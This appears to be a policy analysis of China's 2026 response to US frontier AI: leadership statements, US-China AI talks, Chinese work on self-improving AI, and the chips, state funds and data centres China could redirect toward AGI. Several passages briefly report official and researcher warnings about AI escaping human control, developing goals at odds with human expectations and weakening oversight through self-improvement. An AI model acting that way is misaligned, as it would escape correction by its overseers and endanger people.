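The speech says more about danger than Chinese leaders' speeches usually do. Xi wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and near the end he repeats the need to prevent loss of control. Sheehan traces the phrase about human control back to a 2021 ethics document from a science ministry committee. He also warns safety researchers not to read too much into "emergency response", because China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI was mainly about forbidden content.

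Explaining the change in emphasis, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If she is right, officials become more concerned about control as models become more capable. An official who worries about a model's dangers has already accepted that it is powerful, which is the first thing an advocate of a pivot to AGI would have to persuade him of.

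Near the end of the speech, Xi quotes an ancient saying that a man of wisdom adapts to changes. Sheehan thinks this may mean that the speech sets out the current plan but that China must be ready to change its approach if the technology changes, though he admits he could be over-reading it. Although it is only a proverb, it is the closest Xi came in his 2026 remarks on AI to hinting that the application-first approach is conditional.

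### The refusal to slow down

Officials were more worried in private than Xi's call for openness suggested. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China feared Mythos, a closed American model it could not obtain. By September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had raised the concern publicly in an essay for the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The essay called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a rare official article.

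*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) lists the six risks that Chen identified. The first is threats to China's political system, because hostile forces can use AI to produce rumours cheaply. The others, in order, are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in public administration, and military uses. Chen did not accuse anyone of using the two American models against China, and his list does not include AI that escapes its makers' control by improving itself. If the minister's main fear is political rumour, he has reason to police chatbots but little reason to spend heavily on automated research.

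The next day the Cyberspace Administration issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which covers agents and robots and describes loss of control as a core risk. This was a more substantial response than a speech because it gives developers guidance to follow, though that guidance has no legal force. Separate rules already require public AI services to pass a government security review before launch.

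On 14 September, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China had rejected American calls to slow AI development, even as it warned that the technology threatened its political, economic and social stability. By then, warnings from Anthropic's researchers that AI could escape control and even cause human extinction had drawn attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

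Earlier in the year, the Party newspaper People's Daily (2026) had printed a different view in an interview with the AI scientist Zeng Yi. He said it was better to slow down slightly and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush humanity into disaster. He doubted that today's method of training models on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. He said building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would.

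Zeng and the officials may disagree less than they seem to. Zeng put the main responsibility on advanced countries that were racing ahead without rules. A pause by both sides would preserve the American lead, so China, as the follower, has good reason to refuse an American request to slow down. It would have that reason whether it wanted AGI or only better software for its factories, so its refusal is weak evidence of which it wants.

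### The intelligence explosion reaches a Party journal

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" of runaway self-improvement, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. In July the journal had published an essay that Arcesati read as making a milder point, that human judgement and power need to be preserved in the age of AI.

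The November warning may not be a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for China to slow down or to reach an intelligence explosion first. Still, an intelligence explosion would make a small American lead permanent, and officials who read *Qiushi* have now met the idea in a publication they are expected to take seriously. They could conclude that China must hurry, or that it must reach an agreement with the United States.

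### What Beijing has got from bargaining

So far the leaders have tried to reach an agreement. Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced the most definite result, a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

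The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This was a new name for the existing technology, and China hardly uses it, so the agreement is little evidence that Xi now believes in superintelligence. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the November meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi talks about the risks of "artificial intelligence".

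*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi promoted AI cooperation on the eve of the summit. At the meeting, he asked for closer communication and coordination to keep AI under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The two statements are compatible if Trump will accept a bilateral arrangement but not one that binds all countries. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's brief record of the talks adds little detail.

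Bargaining has given Beijing a way to ask about an American accident, but it gives Beijing no say over American progress and doesn't limit how fast either country can train models. Chips are the most valuable thing Washington could offer, and the two sides were moving further apart on them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips in the background of the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the improved relationship. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

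### Chinese work on self-improving AI

Chinese laboratories took up self-improvement before officials did, and at least one did so before Mythos. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said her team had begun to see a practical path to it. Some of the Chinese interest therefore can't be a reaction to Anthropic's announcement in June, although it probably made the subject more fashionable.

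By the autumn the idea was common at companies such as Zhipu and Tencent. On 2 November *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang had called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. He thought systems able to improve their own development could transform research and would make human oversight harder.

Chinese researchers don't all mean the same thing by self-improvement, even at Tang's own company, Zhipu. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a loop in which a model gets a body, acts in the physical world, observes the result and uses it to correct itself. Alibaba's Wu Yongming also thinks the loop can't be completed with stored data alone, because such data contains only what people have already expressed. Such loops would be slower than the American version, which needs little more than software and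 chips.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, the most ambitious Chinese publication on the subject, appeared in mid-September. It involved 35 researchers and divided self-improving AI into five levels, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that the researchers came from leading universities and large technology companies, and that they described how increasingly autonomous systems could eventually refine their own abilities.

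The roadmap is useful evidence because researchers from prominent institutions wrote it and put "recursive self-improvement" in the title. The laboratories that Qian described had avoided the American name for such work. A roadmap is easy to produce, though, and this one doesn't show that China has reached any particular level or that the state has agreed to pay for the next. If Beijing later decides to pursue recursive self-improvement, officials will easily find people who can explain what to fund.

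### Three futures for a Chinese Mythos

Beijing's responses so far have been to American models. In July, ChinaTalk considered how Beijing would respond to an equally capable Chinese model, using a hypothetical Zhipu model called GLM 6.

In the first scenario, Zhipu releases the model openly, as it did with earlier ones. Within days, security researchers discover that it can find unknown software flaws. Beijing tolerates the release because Chinese AI is suddenly winning customers worldwide, but it examines every later model much more closely.

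The second is a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, the restricted access that Anthropic arranged for Mythos. Ministries and state companies such as the electricity grid operator get the model first and use it to repair their systems, while the security ministry searches for weaknesses to exploit abroad. No official wants to be blamed for approving a wider release, so they keep evaluating the model until American progress forces them to approve one. The public eventually gets a weakened version.

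In the third, the state keeps the real model for itself. Zhipu becomes the national champion, and the government "persuades" other laboratories to give Zhipu much of their compute.

ChinaTalk's writers gave these odds, in per cent:

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Aqib | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Lily | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene | 55 together with staged access | 55 together with open release | 45 |

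Only the third scenario involves a pivot, since the other two don't take chips from other laboratories for a national effort. Even in the third, the state wants a hacking weapon, and AGI would be at most a later benefit. If these writers are right, a Chinese Mythos would most likely bring tighter control without a pivot.

Jordan expects access to tighten because the benefits of openness are spread thinly, while its harms fall on a powerful and suspicious security apparatus. Aqib considered open release more likely after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open model, without visible fuss. Lily raises a problem that also applies to a pivot. Everyone in China who knows enough to brief the leaders about frontier AI also has a stake in the AI race, so the leaders may hear too little about risk and too much about opportunity.

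Over the following month Beijing let the open releases stand. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop a company from publishing a model whenever it likes, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a serious danger of cyberattack on China might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because surveillance of the Chinese internet is already thorough and running the best models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

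This supports the first scenario less than it appears to, because that scenario's condition had not yet been met. Webster notes that an American and British government assessment rated the top Chinese models significantly behind in hacking ability. Beijing had allowed the release of models that were not very dangerous, as all three scenarios would predict. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

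He also mentions a practical reason for openness. Chinese companies have too few chips to train new models and serve all their users at the same time, and publishing a model lets other people run it on their own hardware. If a pivot to AGI ended open releases, these companies would either lose users or have to use more of their chips to serve them, unless the state found them more chips.

### Speed, control or negotiation

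Sorting the year's responses by what officials did, and not only by what they said, makes the pattern clearer.

| | What the Chinese state did | What officials said or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Its AI fund invested in DeepSeek | Xi called for an overhaul of the innovation system, and Beijing refused to slow down |
| Control | The Cyberspace Administration issued guidance on agents, robots and loss of control | Regulators considered limits on foreign access, and Xi called for new laws and early warning |
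| Negotiation | It agreed with Washington on a channel for AI incidents | Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control |

Most of the changes after April involved control and negotiation. The evidence that Beijing tried to speed up is the weakest. There is no evidence that the investment in DeepSeek was a response to Mythos, refusing to slow down only maintains the existing pace, and an overhaul of the innovation system could take years and benefit every field of technology, not just AI. The people who most clearly wanted to go faster, Zhou Hongyi and Huang Ping, don't make policy.

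Control and negotiation might later help China pivot to AGI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects stricter testing before release. A state that tests every model also learns which laboratory is ahead and what its model can do, which would help it choose a national champion later. Talks with Washington can give Chinese chipmakers more time. But none of the responses visible by the end of November took chips, money or researchers away from another aim in order to build AGI.

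Beijing's reaction gives the most support to the view that its application-first approach is a lasting preference. When American laboratories said they were close to automating their own research, Xi praised AI Plus and offered weather warnings to developing countries, and the planners later promised to deepen AI Plus through 2030. But China's leaders may not have believed the laboratories, in which case their reaction doesn't show that they would keep the policy if they did believe such a claim.

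Beijing's reaction also fits the hedge. A fast follower would refuse to slow down, let its companies stay close behind and wait for better evidence, while trying to get what it could from negotiation. Li and Chen both feared what American models could do to China, but their fears did not lead to a transfer of resources. Xi's public remarks contain no sign that the top leaders had come to expect a lasting American lead. If they had, the lack of a transfer would count against the hedge.

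The events of 2026 counted most against the strong claim that AGI is already the Chinese state's top priority. A government with that priority could easily have used Mythos to justify demanding sacrifices, but outsiders saw none. The weaker claim, that AGI is one of several things parts of the state want, gained slight support because research on self-improvement was now public and had been presented at a state-backed forum. A secret programme remains possible, and officials' public statements could not rule one out.

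It is also early, only eight months after Anthropic disclosed Mythos and six months after it said that self-improvement was getting closer. The State Council took 16 months to produce an AI plan after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and that plan didn't require it to take anything away from anyone. If Chinese leaders were seriously debating a pivot in December 2026, they would not be late by their own standards.

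## How fast compute could be redirected

If China's leaders decided to pivot to AGI, they could get some of the compute within weeks by moving chips that companies already run. A cluster on the scale of the largest American ones would take much longer, because it needs many similar chips in one place.

### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips Chinese companies get through every channel and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 14 per cent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

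| Where the compute comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

His colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need, and also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because Corvino's total depends heavily on the share of chips he assumed to be in use. According to ChinaTalk, the workloads he could identify need only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and he assumed that 20 per cent of China's chips are busy at any moment. His total would fall to 1.9 million if the share were 30 per cent and rise to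 5.6 million if it were 10 per cent.

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts China's share of world compute much lower, at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made by Chinese companies other than Huawei. Its separate study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), adds about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

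Official Chinese figures provide a rough check on Zakaria's finding of 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese soil. They are given in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second), and an H100 does almost exactly one petaflop. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, gives a total of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025, which is close to Zakaria's number. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives about 2.2 million for June 2026. American companies were buying chips too, so China's share of the world total may not have risen.

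Epoch AI treats Chinese buyers as a single group, so spending is the best clue to who owns the chips. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, largely in cloud computing and data centres. Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. State telecoms companies own another large share of the chips, and local governments paid for many of the smaller sites. The biggest overseas item in Zakaria's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance.

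Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a Chinese programme had seized every AI chip in the country at that time and combined them without loss, it would have had about as much compute as OpenAI.

### Moving a company's own chips

The fastest way to redirect compute is for companies that both train models and serve users to move chips from serving to training. They can do this without a government decision, probably within days or weeks. Companies already move chips from training to serving. Corvino assumes that Chinese clusters are used for training about four months a year and stand idle or serve users between runs.

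Many of the chips that serve users are bad at training, however. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 has plenty of memory but only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so it is well suited to serving users but slow at training. Corvino points out that Chinese companies need their best chips, such as the H800 and smuggled Blackwells, for training. A company short of those could turn off its chatbot and still be unable to train a much larger model.

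Chips designed for serving users are more useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Thousands of copies of the model can attempt tasks on separate machines, and each copy needs only an occasional update. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which one data centre did the training while a second, with serving chips, attempted the tasks. With a simple method of sending updates, every chip at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for the new model. A better method required only the first two chips to wait for the long-distance transfer. They waited 2.5 seconds, then passed the model on to the others.

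An AI system that automates research by designing and testing better models spends much of its time running rather than training, and Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models. If recursive self-improvement turned out to be the route to AGI, China's large stock of H20s would be more useful than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

### Why pooled chips are worth less than their sum

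Pooling chips across companies would probably take months. The state would have to pick a laboratory, settle what the other companies got in return and move their customers elsewhere. Engineers would then have to make the chips work together. When a large model is trained, each chip does part of a calculation and passes on the result, so a slow chip or connection delays all the others.

Chinese data centres contain many different chips, and *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) measured how much this can slow training. The researchers trained a small language model with 32 layers on chips from two vendors, whose specifications match Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. One chip was faster in practice but had half as much memory. When the researchers divided the layers by speed, the faster chip ran out of memory and the job crashed. When they divided the layers by memory, the job ran, but the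 faster chip sat idle 59 per cent of the time, waiting for the other. Together the chips reached only 35 per cent of their combined speed, which was less than either type managed alone.

That result is for a simple way of dividing the work, and better ones exist. The software that Meng and colleagues built compares more than 31,000 arrangements in under half a minute, and lets chips that are short of memory recalculate some results instead of storing them. This should recover part of the loss. But the problem arises even within a single product line. Three versions of the Ascend 910B differ in speed, memory and communication, and *ETH* (2026) presents a method for combining them.

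Software is another obstacle, because programs for Nvidia's chips use a system called CUDA, while those for Huawei's use one called CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (2025) says this makes it impossible to merge the two kinds of data centre into one seamless cloud. Chinese companies have also built their own ways of joining chips. Global Neighbours describes an Alibaba server with 128 of the company's own chips and a planned Baidu system with 256. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's connections between chips carry less than half as much data as Nvidia's, and common programming tools support them less well.

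Distance makes it harder to train a model across several data centres. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates training across two sites and finds that they work best 10 to 100 kilometres apart. Chinese engineers have made good progress at about that range. *MatchRDMA* (2026) cites trials over 100 and 120 kilometres, and *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment on Huawei equipment that cut chips' idle time by up to 79 per cent. China could therefore link several data centres around one city, but many of its newer ones are in the far north and west, where power is cheap.

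Sites that are far apart can train a model together by working separately and combining their results periodically. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tried this with a small model on three supercomputers. When the sites combined their work every 1,000 steps, communication added only 6 per cent to the running time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at one site. The paper calls the value of such training "operational rather than competitive".

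Finally, many Chinese sites are too small to matter. An HSBC analyst said in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) that some state-backed data centres stood idle because they were too small or too far from the big cities. Tom's Hardware reported that many were running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that local authorities had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months. The NDRC has since banned small computing centres funded by local governments. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) counts 42 clusters with 10,000 chips. At that size they would hold 420,000 chips in total, about a tenth of the more than four million in Zakaria's count, though some clusters are certainly larger.

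### What the national computing network can do

China has a national computing network meant to link its scattered chips. In April 2026, planners gave it the same status as the water and electricity grids. It has eight main hubs, ten clusters and three zones that pair data centres with power supply. More than 70 high-capacity data routes connect them. An online marketplace lets over 200 providers sell computing time to more than 10,000 businesses.

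A company submits a job to the network, and the platform finds a data centre with room for it. This suits the many small jobs that AI Plus creates, such as running a model for a hospital or adapting one for a factory, because each fits inside a single site. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer noted that Chinese organisations use shared cloud services much less than American ones and keep chips in small data centres of their own. The network also deals with the waste this causes.

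A booking system can't turn the sites into one machine, because it doesn't change their chips, their software or the distances between them. But it could help a large training run by moving small jobs out of a big data centre so that one laboratory could use all of it. It also shows officials what computing power the country has. By the end of March 2026 the state's monitoring platform covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaflops, according to CGTN (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that in September the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide.

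The state may be able to see a company's chips without being able to direct their use. When Bloomberg reported in June on plans for the network, it was unclear how the state's data centres would work alongside those of Alibaba and Tencent, which hold many of the chips a frontier training run would need.

### A worked example

The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

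Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Even good engineers achieve less than half. According to *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026), Meta achieved about 38 to 43 per cent when training Llama 3.

Suppose that a frontier model needs 10²⁷ operations, a round number chosen for illustration, and that one Chinese company has 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 in one place. Each is rated at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes

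10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or 293 days.

Now suppose the state adds 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, at 256 trillion operations per second each, and 1.5 million H20s, at 148 trillion each. These are roughly all the chips of both types in China. The table shows the results if the pool works as well as a single cluster, and if it suffers the loss that Meng and colleagues measured, which cuts utilisation from 40 to 14 per cent. The last row shows a different plan, in which the state gathers 300,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips at one site and runs them at 30 per cent utilisation.

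| Set-up | Chips | Utilisation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's cluster | 100,000 | 40% | 293 days |
| National pool with no losses | 2.2 million | 40% | 61 days |
| National pool with mixed-chip losses | 2.2 million | 14% | 174 days |
| One site with identical chips | 300,000 | 30% | 169 days |

With realistic losses, 22 times as many chips would make the run less than twice as fast. If utilisation fell to about 8 per cent, the pool would be no faster than the company alone. That could easily happen, because Meng and colleagues did not have to link sites hundreds of kilometres apart, as the pool would. Even without that fall, if the state took six months to assemble the pool, its run would end about two months later than if a company had started at once with its own chips.

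The 300,000 identical chips perform as well as the whole pool and leave every H20 and 910B free for other uses. A competent planner would therefore concentrate one type of chip at one site and give the laboratory the rest for experiments and reinforcement learning. But 300,000 is nearly half of all the 910Cs in Zakaria's count, and most would have to be taken from data centres where they were already in use. The site would also need enough power and cooling.

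### Building new data centres

A new data centre takes a year or more to build, and most Chinese projects are small by American standards. The city of Beijing added 22,000 petaflops in the first half of 2026, the equivalent of about 22,000 H100s. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city aimed to add another 50,000 petaflops in the second half. Even if it met that target, its total would be less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

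China is moving to larger clusters. In July the Chinese company Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips. In September the industry ministry published a plan for more clusters of at least 100,000 chips, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. The ministry wants national capacity to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, which is about 10 million H100-equivalents, or twice what Google owned at the end of 2025.

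On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint to spend about two trillion yuan on data centres over five years, mostly with government bonds and state funds. State telecoms companies would run most of the sites and link them by 2028. At least 80 per cent of the technology, including the chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Adding the power grid could bring the total to five trillion yuan. Bloomberg's sources said the talks were at an early stage and that the sum left out spending by private companies.

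Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the two trillion yuan figure in January 2025. That is about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were due to invest $760 billion in 2026. Building is cheaper in China, but not by enough to close that gap. The plan also doesn't look like a pivot to AGI, since one of its aims is to spread AI through health care, transport and city management. But it would leave China with large, connected sites that a later government programme could take over.

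In a pivot to AGI, China would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity, the one input it has in abundance. Its solar capacity grew by 315 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures that Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University gave DigiChina. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year, and China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. Solar panels produce power for only part of the day, so these figures overstate how many data centres the new panels could run, but the margin is still very large. In Inner Mongolia, green power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and data centres can cool themselves with outside air for nearly ten months a year.

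### Buying and renting foreign chips

Buying from Nvidia would be the quickest way for China to add good training chips, but it has mostly chosen not to. The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. The United States later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the faster H200. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that shipments had not yet begun. A month earlier, nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed an official security review, allowing them to be used more widely.

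If Beijing allowed imports of the H200, China would gain a valuable chip, about as fast as the H100. A million H200s would increase the compute in Zakaria's estimate by more than a third, and they would all be the same type. But Beijing would be giving up some of the protection it offers Chinese chipmakers, whose sales fund their next generation of chips. The imports would also depend on Washington, which could withdraw permission as soon as it suspected a pivot, so China would have to buy the chips before it needed them, or at least before anyone knew what they were for.

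Renting has the same weakness. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in foreign data centres, and nobody knows how many they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the range at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That would be a problem for a run split between China and Malaysia, but a company could do the whole run at the foreign site and send home only the finished model. The bigger difficulty is that Beijing can't requisition chips abroad and Washington could cut off access to them, including those in Johor, Malaysia, which may be among the best that a Chinese company can use.

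### Making more chips and memory

Expanding chip production would take years, because the shortage of foreign machines that held back the national chip fund also limits SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. Schaefer told DigiChina that high-end chipmaking in China is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little more to speed it up. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed them data, and China's AI industry still depends on imports for this memory.

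Huawei had supplied about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs by the time of Zakaria's count, the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in roughly two years. All other Chinese chipmakers had supplied about 200,000. Output since then can be roughly estimated from official figures for national capacity, which rose by nearly 600,000 petaflops in the first half of 2026. If Chinese factories made every chip behind that increase and kept up the pace, they would produce about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in the year, compared with the roughly 1.3 million that OpenAI alone added in 2025. Actual Chinese output is probably lower, because some of the new capacity must have come from smuggled chips and older stock.

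The best official guide to 2027 is the industry ministry's target for 2030, which implies an average of 1.7 million new H100-equivalents a year from all sources. That would be much slower percentage growth than the 177 per cent China recorded in the year to June 2026. The ministry may have set a target it was sure to meet, but it also had strong reason to boast about chip production and still didn't forecast a surge. If Beijing decided to pivot to AGI in early 2027, it would mostly have to rely on the chips already in the country and those the factories were already due to produce.

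### What China would have to give up

The obvious source of more chips would be the services that AI Plus depends on. Corvino estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes installed chips equivalent to about 431,000 H100s. If the state turned off every AI chatbot, business service and recommendation system in the country, it would free about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, much of it in chips that are poor at training.

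Some cuts would also free far less compute than others. Corvino estimates that about 300 million people use AI only casually and that together they need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Taking away their chatbots would annoy a large part of the population and free almost no compute. Surveillance, military and industrial systems take perhaps 45,000, though he has little confidence in that number, and the Party would protect most of them. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps take about 30,000. Businesses that build AI into their own work use more than any other group, at about 50,000. AI Plus is meant to create these customers, so taking their chips would undo a policy that officials had spent years promoting.

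If Corvino is right that four-fifths of China's chips are idle at any given moment, Beijing could start a pivot with those chips without disrupting these customers. But many of the idle chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run, and others are in the small sites that are least useful for a frontier model. A pivot that needed good chips in large clusters would still take them from the leading companies, which are already short of them.

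Redirecting chips from existing uses would also become more disruptive over time. Worldwide use of AI models has been growing about fivefold a year, and Corvino sees no particular reason to think China is different. If officials meet their AI Plus targets for 2027, many more factories, hospitals and government offices will rely on chips that a pivot might take away. If China waited for clearer evidence of AGI, it would have more chips to redirect, but more people would have reason to object.

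## How fast money and researchers could be redirected

Chinese leaders could redirect money much faster than they could redirect chips. State institutions already supply a large share of the capital for technology companies, and many of these institutions can invest without waiting for a new budget. Researchers would be harder to redirect, because few people have trained a frontier model and most of them work for competing companies.

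### How state money reaches AI companies

State-affiliated investors made more than 90 per cent of the commitments that one data company tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The state's direct share of AI investment is smaller, at about 25 per cent for the whole industry in 2026 and 47 per cent for chips and servers, according to *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026). Chen's figure counts commitments to investment funds, while the lower figures count money going into AI companies.

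Much of the state's money passes through government guidance funds, which officials set up to invest in favoured industries and attract private capital to them. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) reports that these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments by the end of 2024. Officials could not simply spend that sum on AGI, because it includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid in, as well as funds for infrastructure.

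Guidance funds are also slow. Their national managers rarely pick companies. A 100-billion-yuan venture fund launched in 2025, for example, invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private managers usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they want visible results before they move, and they often require a company to invest in the local economy. Private managers want protection, and more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let the investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable. A laboratory that might need years to reach AGI would find such terms hard to accept.

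These funds also spread their money widely. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, they put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade and invested even in poorer regions, whereas private investors cluster near the coast. The AI firms they backed had produced less software than privately funded ones before the investment but grew faster afterwards. That record suits a policy of spreading AI through the economy, but a pivot to AGI would need a lot of money in very few places.

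National funds have fewer layers. The chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in its third round, and the national AI fund has 60 billion. State banks can also lend quickly, especially for equipment they could seize if the borrower defaulted. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026) reports that 54.3 per cent of computing projects involve leasing finance, in which a finance company buys the machines and the user pays rent. Such financing suits data centres, but a research laboratory has little that a bank could resell. Officials can help a laboratory by buying its services, though they would normally pay only once it had something to sell.

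The times in this table are rough estimates of how long each channel would take to deliver money after an order from the top.

| Channel | Best suited to | Time to pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds | Many small companies in many places | A year or more |
| National chip fund | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Months, then years before more chips appear |
| National AI fund | Direct stakes in AI companies | 2 to 6 months |
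| State-owned companies and insurers | Large stakes in a few laboratories | 1 to 4 months |
| State banks | Data centres and equipment | Weeks to months |
| Directed purchasing | Companies with a finished product | The next round of contracts |

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, shows how quickly state money can reach a company that says its aim is AGI. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from almost 30 investors. State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent, or 28 billion yuan, up from 2 per cent in the first round in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two financial firms, CITIC Securities and CICC.

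The national AI fund played only a small part in that increase. It invested one billion yuan in June, which was about all the state money in the first round, and another billion in October. Altogether it has put about 3 per cent of its capital into China's best-known AGI laboratory. The rest of the state money in October came from companies and financial institutions that also invest for profit, and it is unclear whether anyone in government told them to take part.

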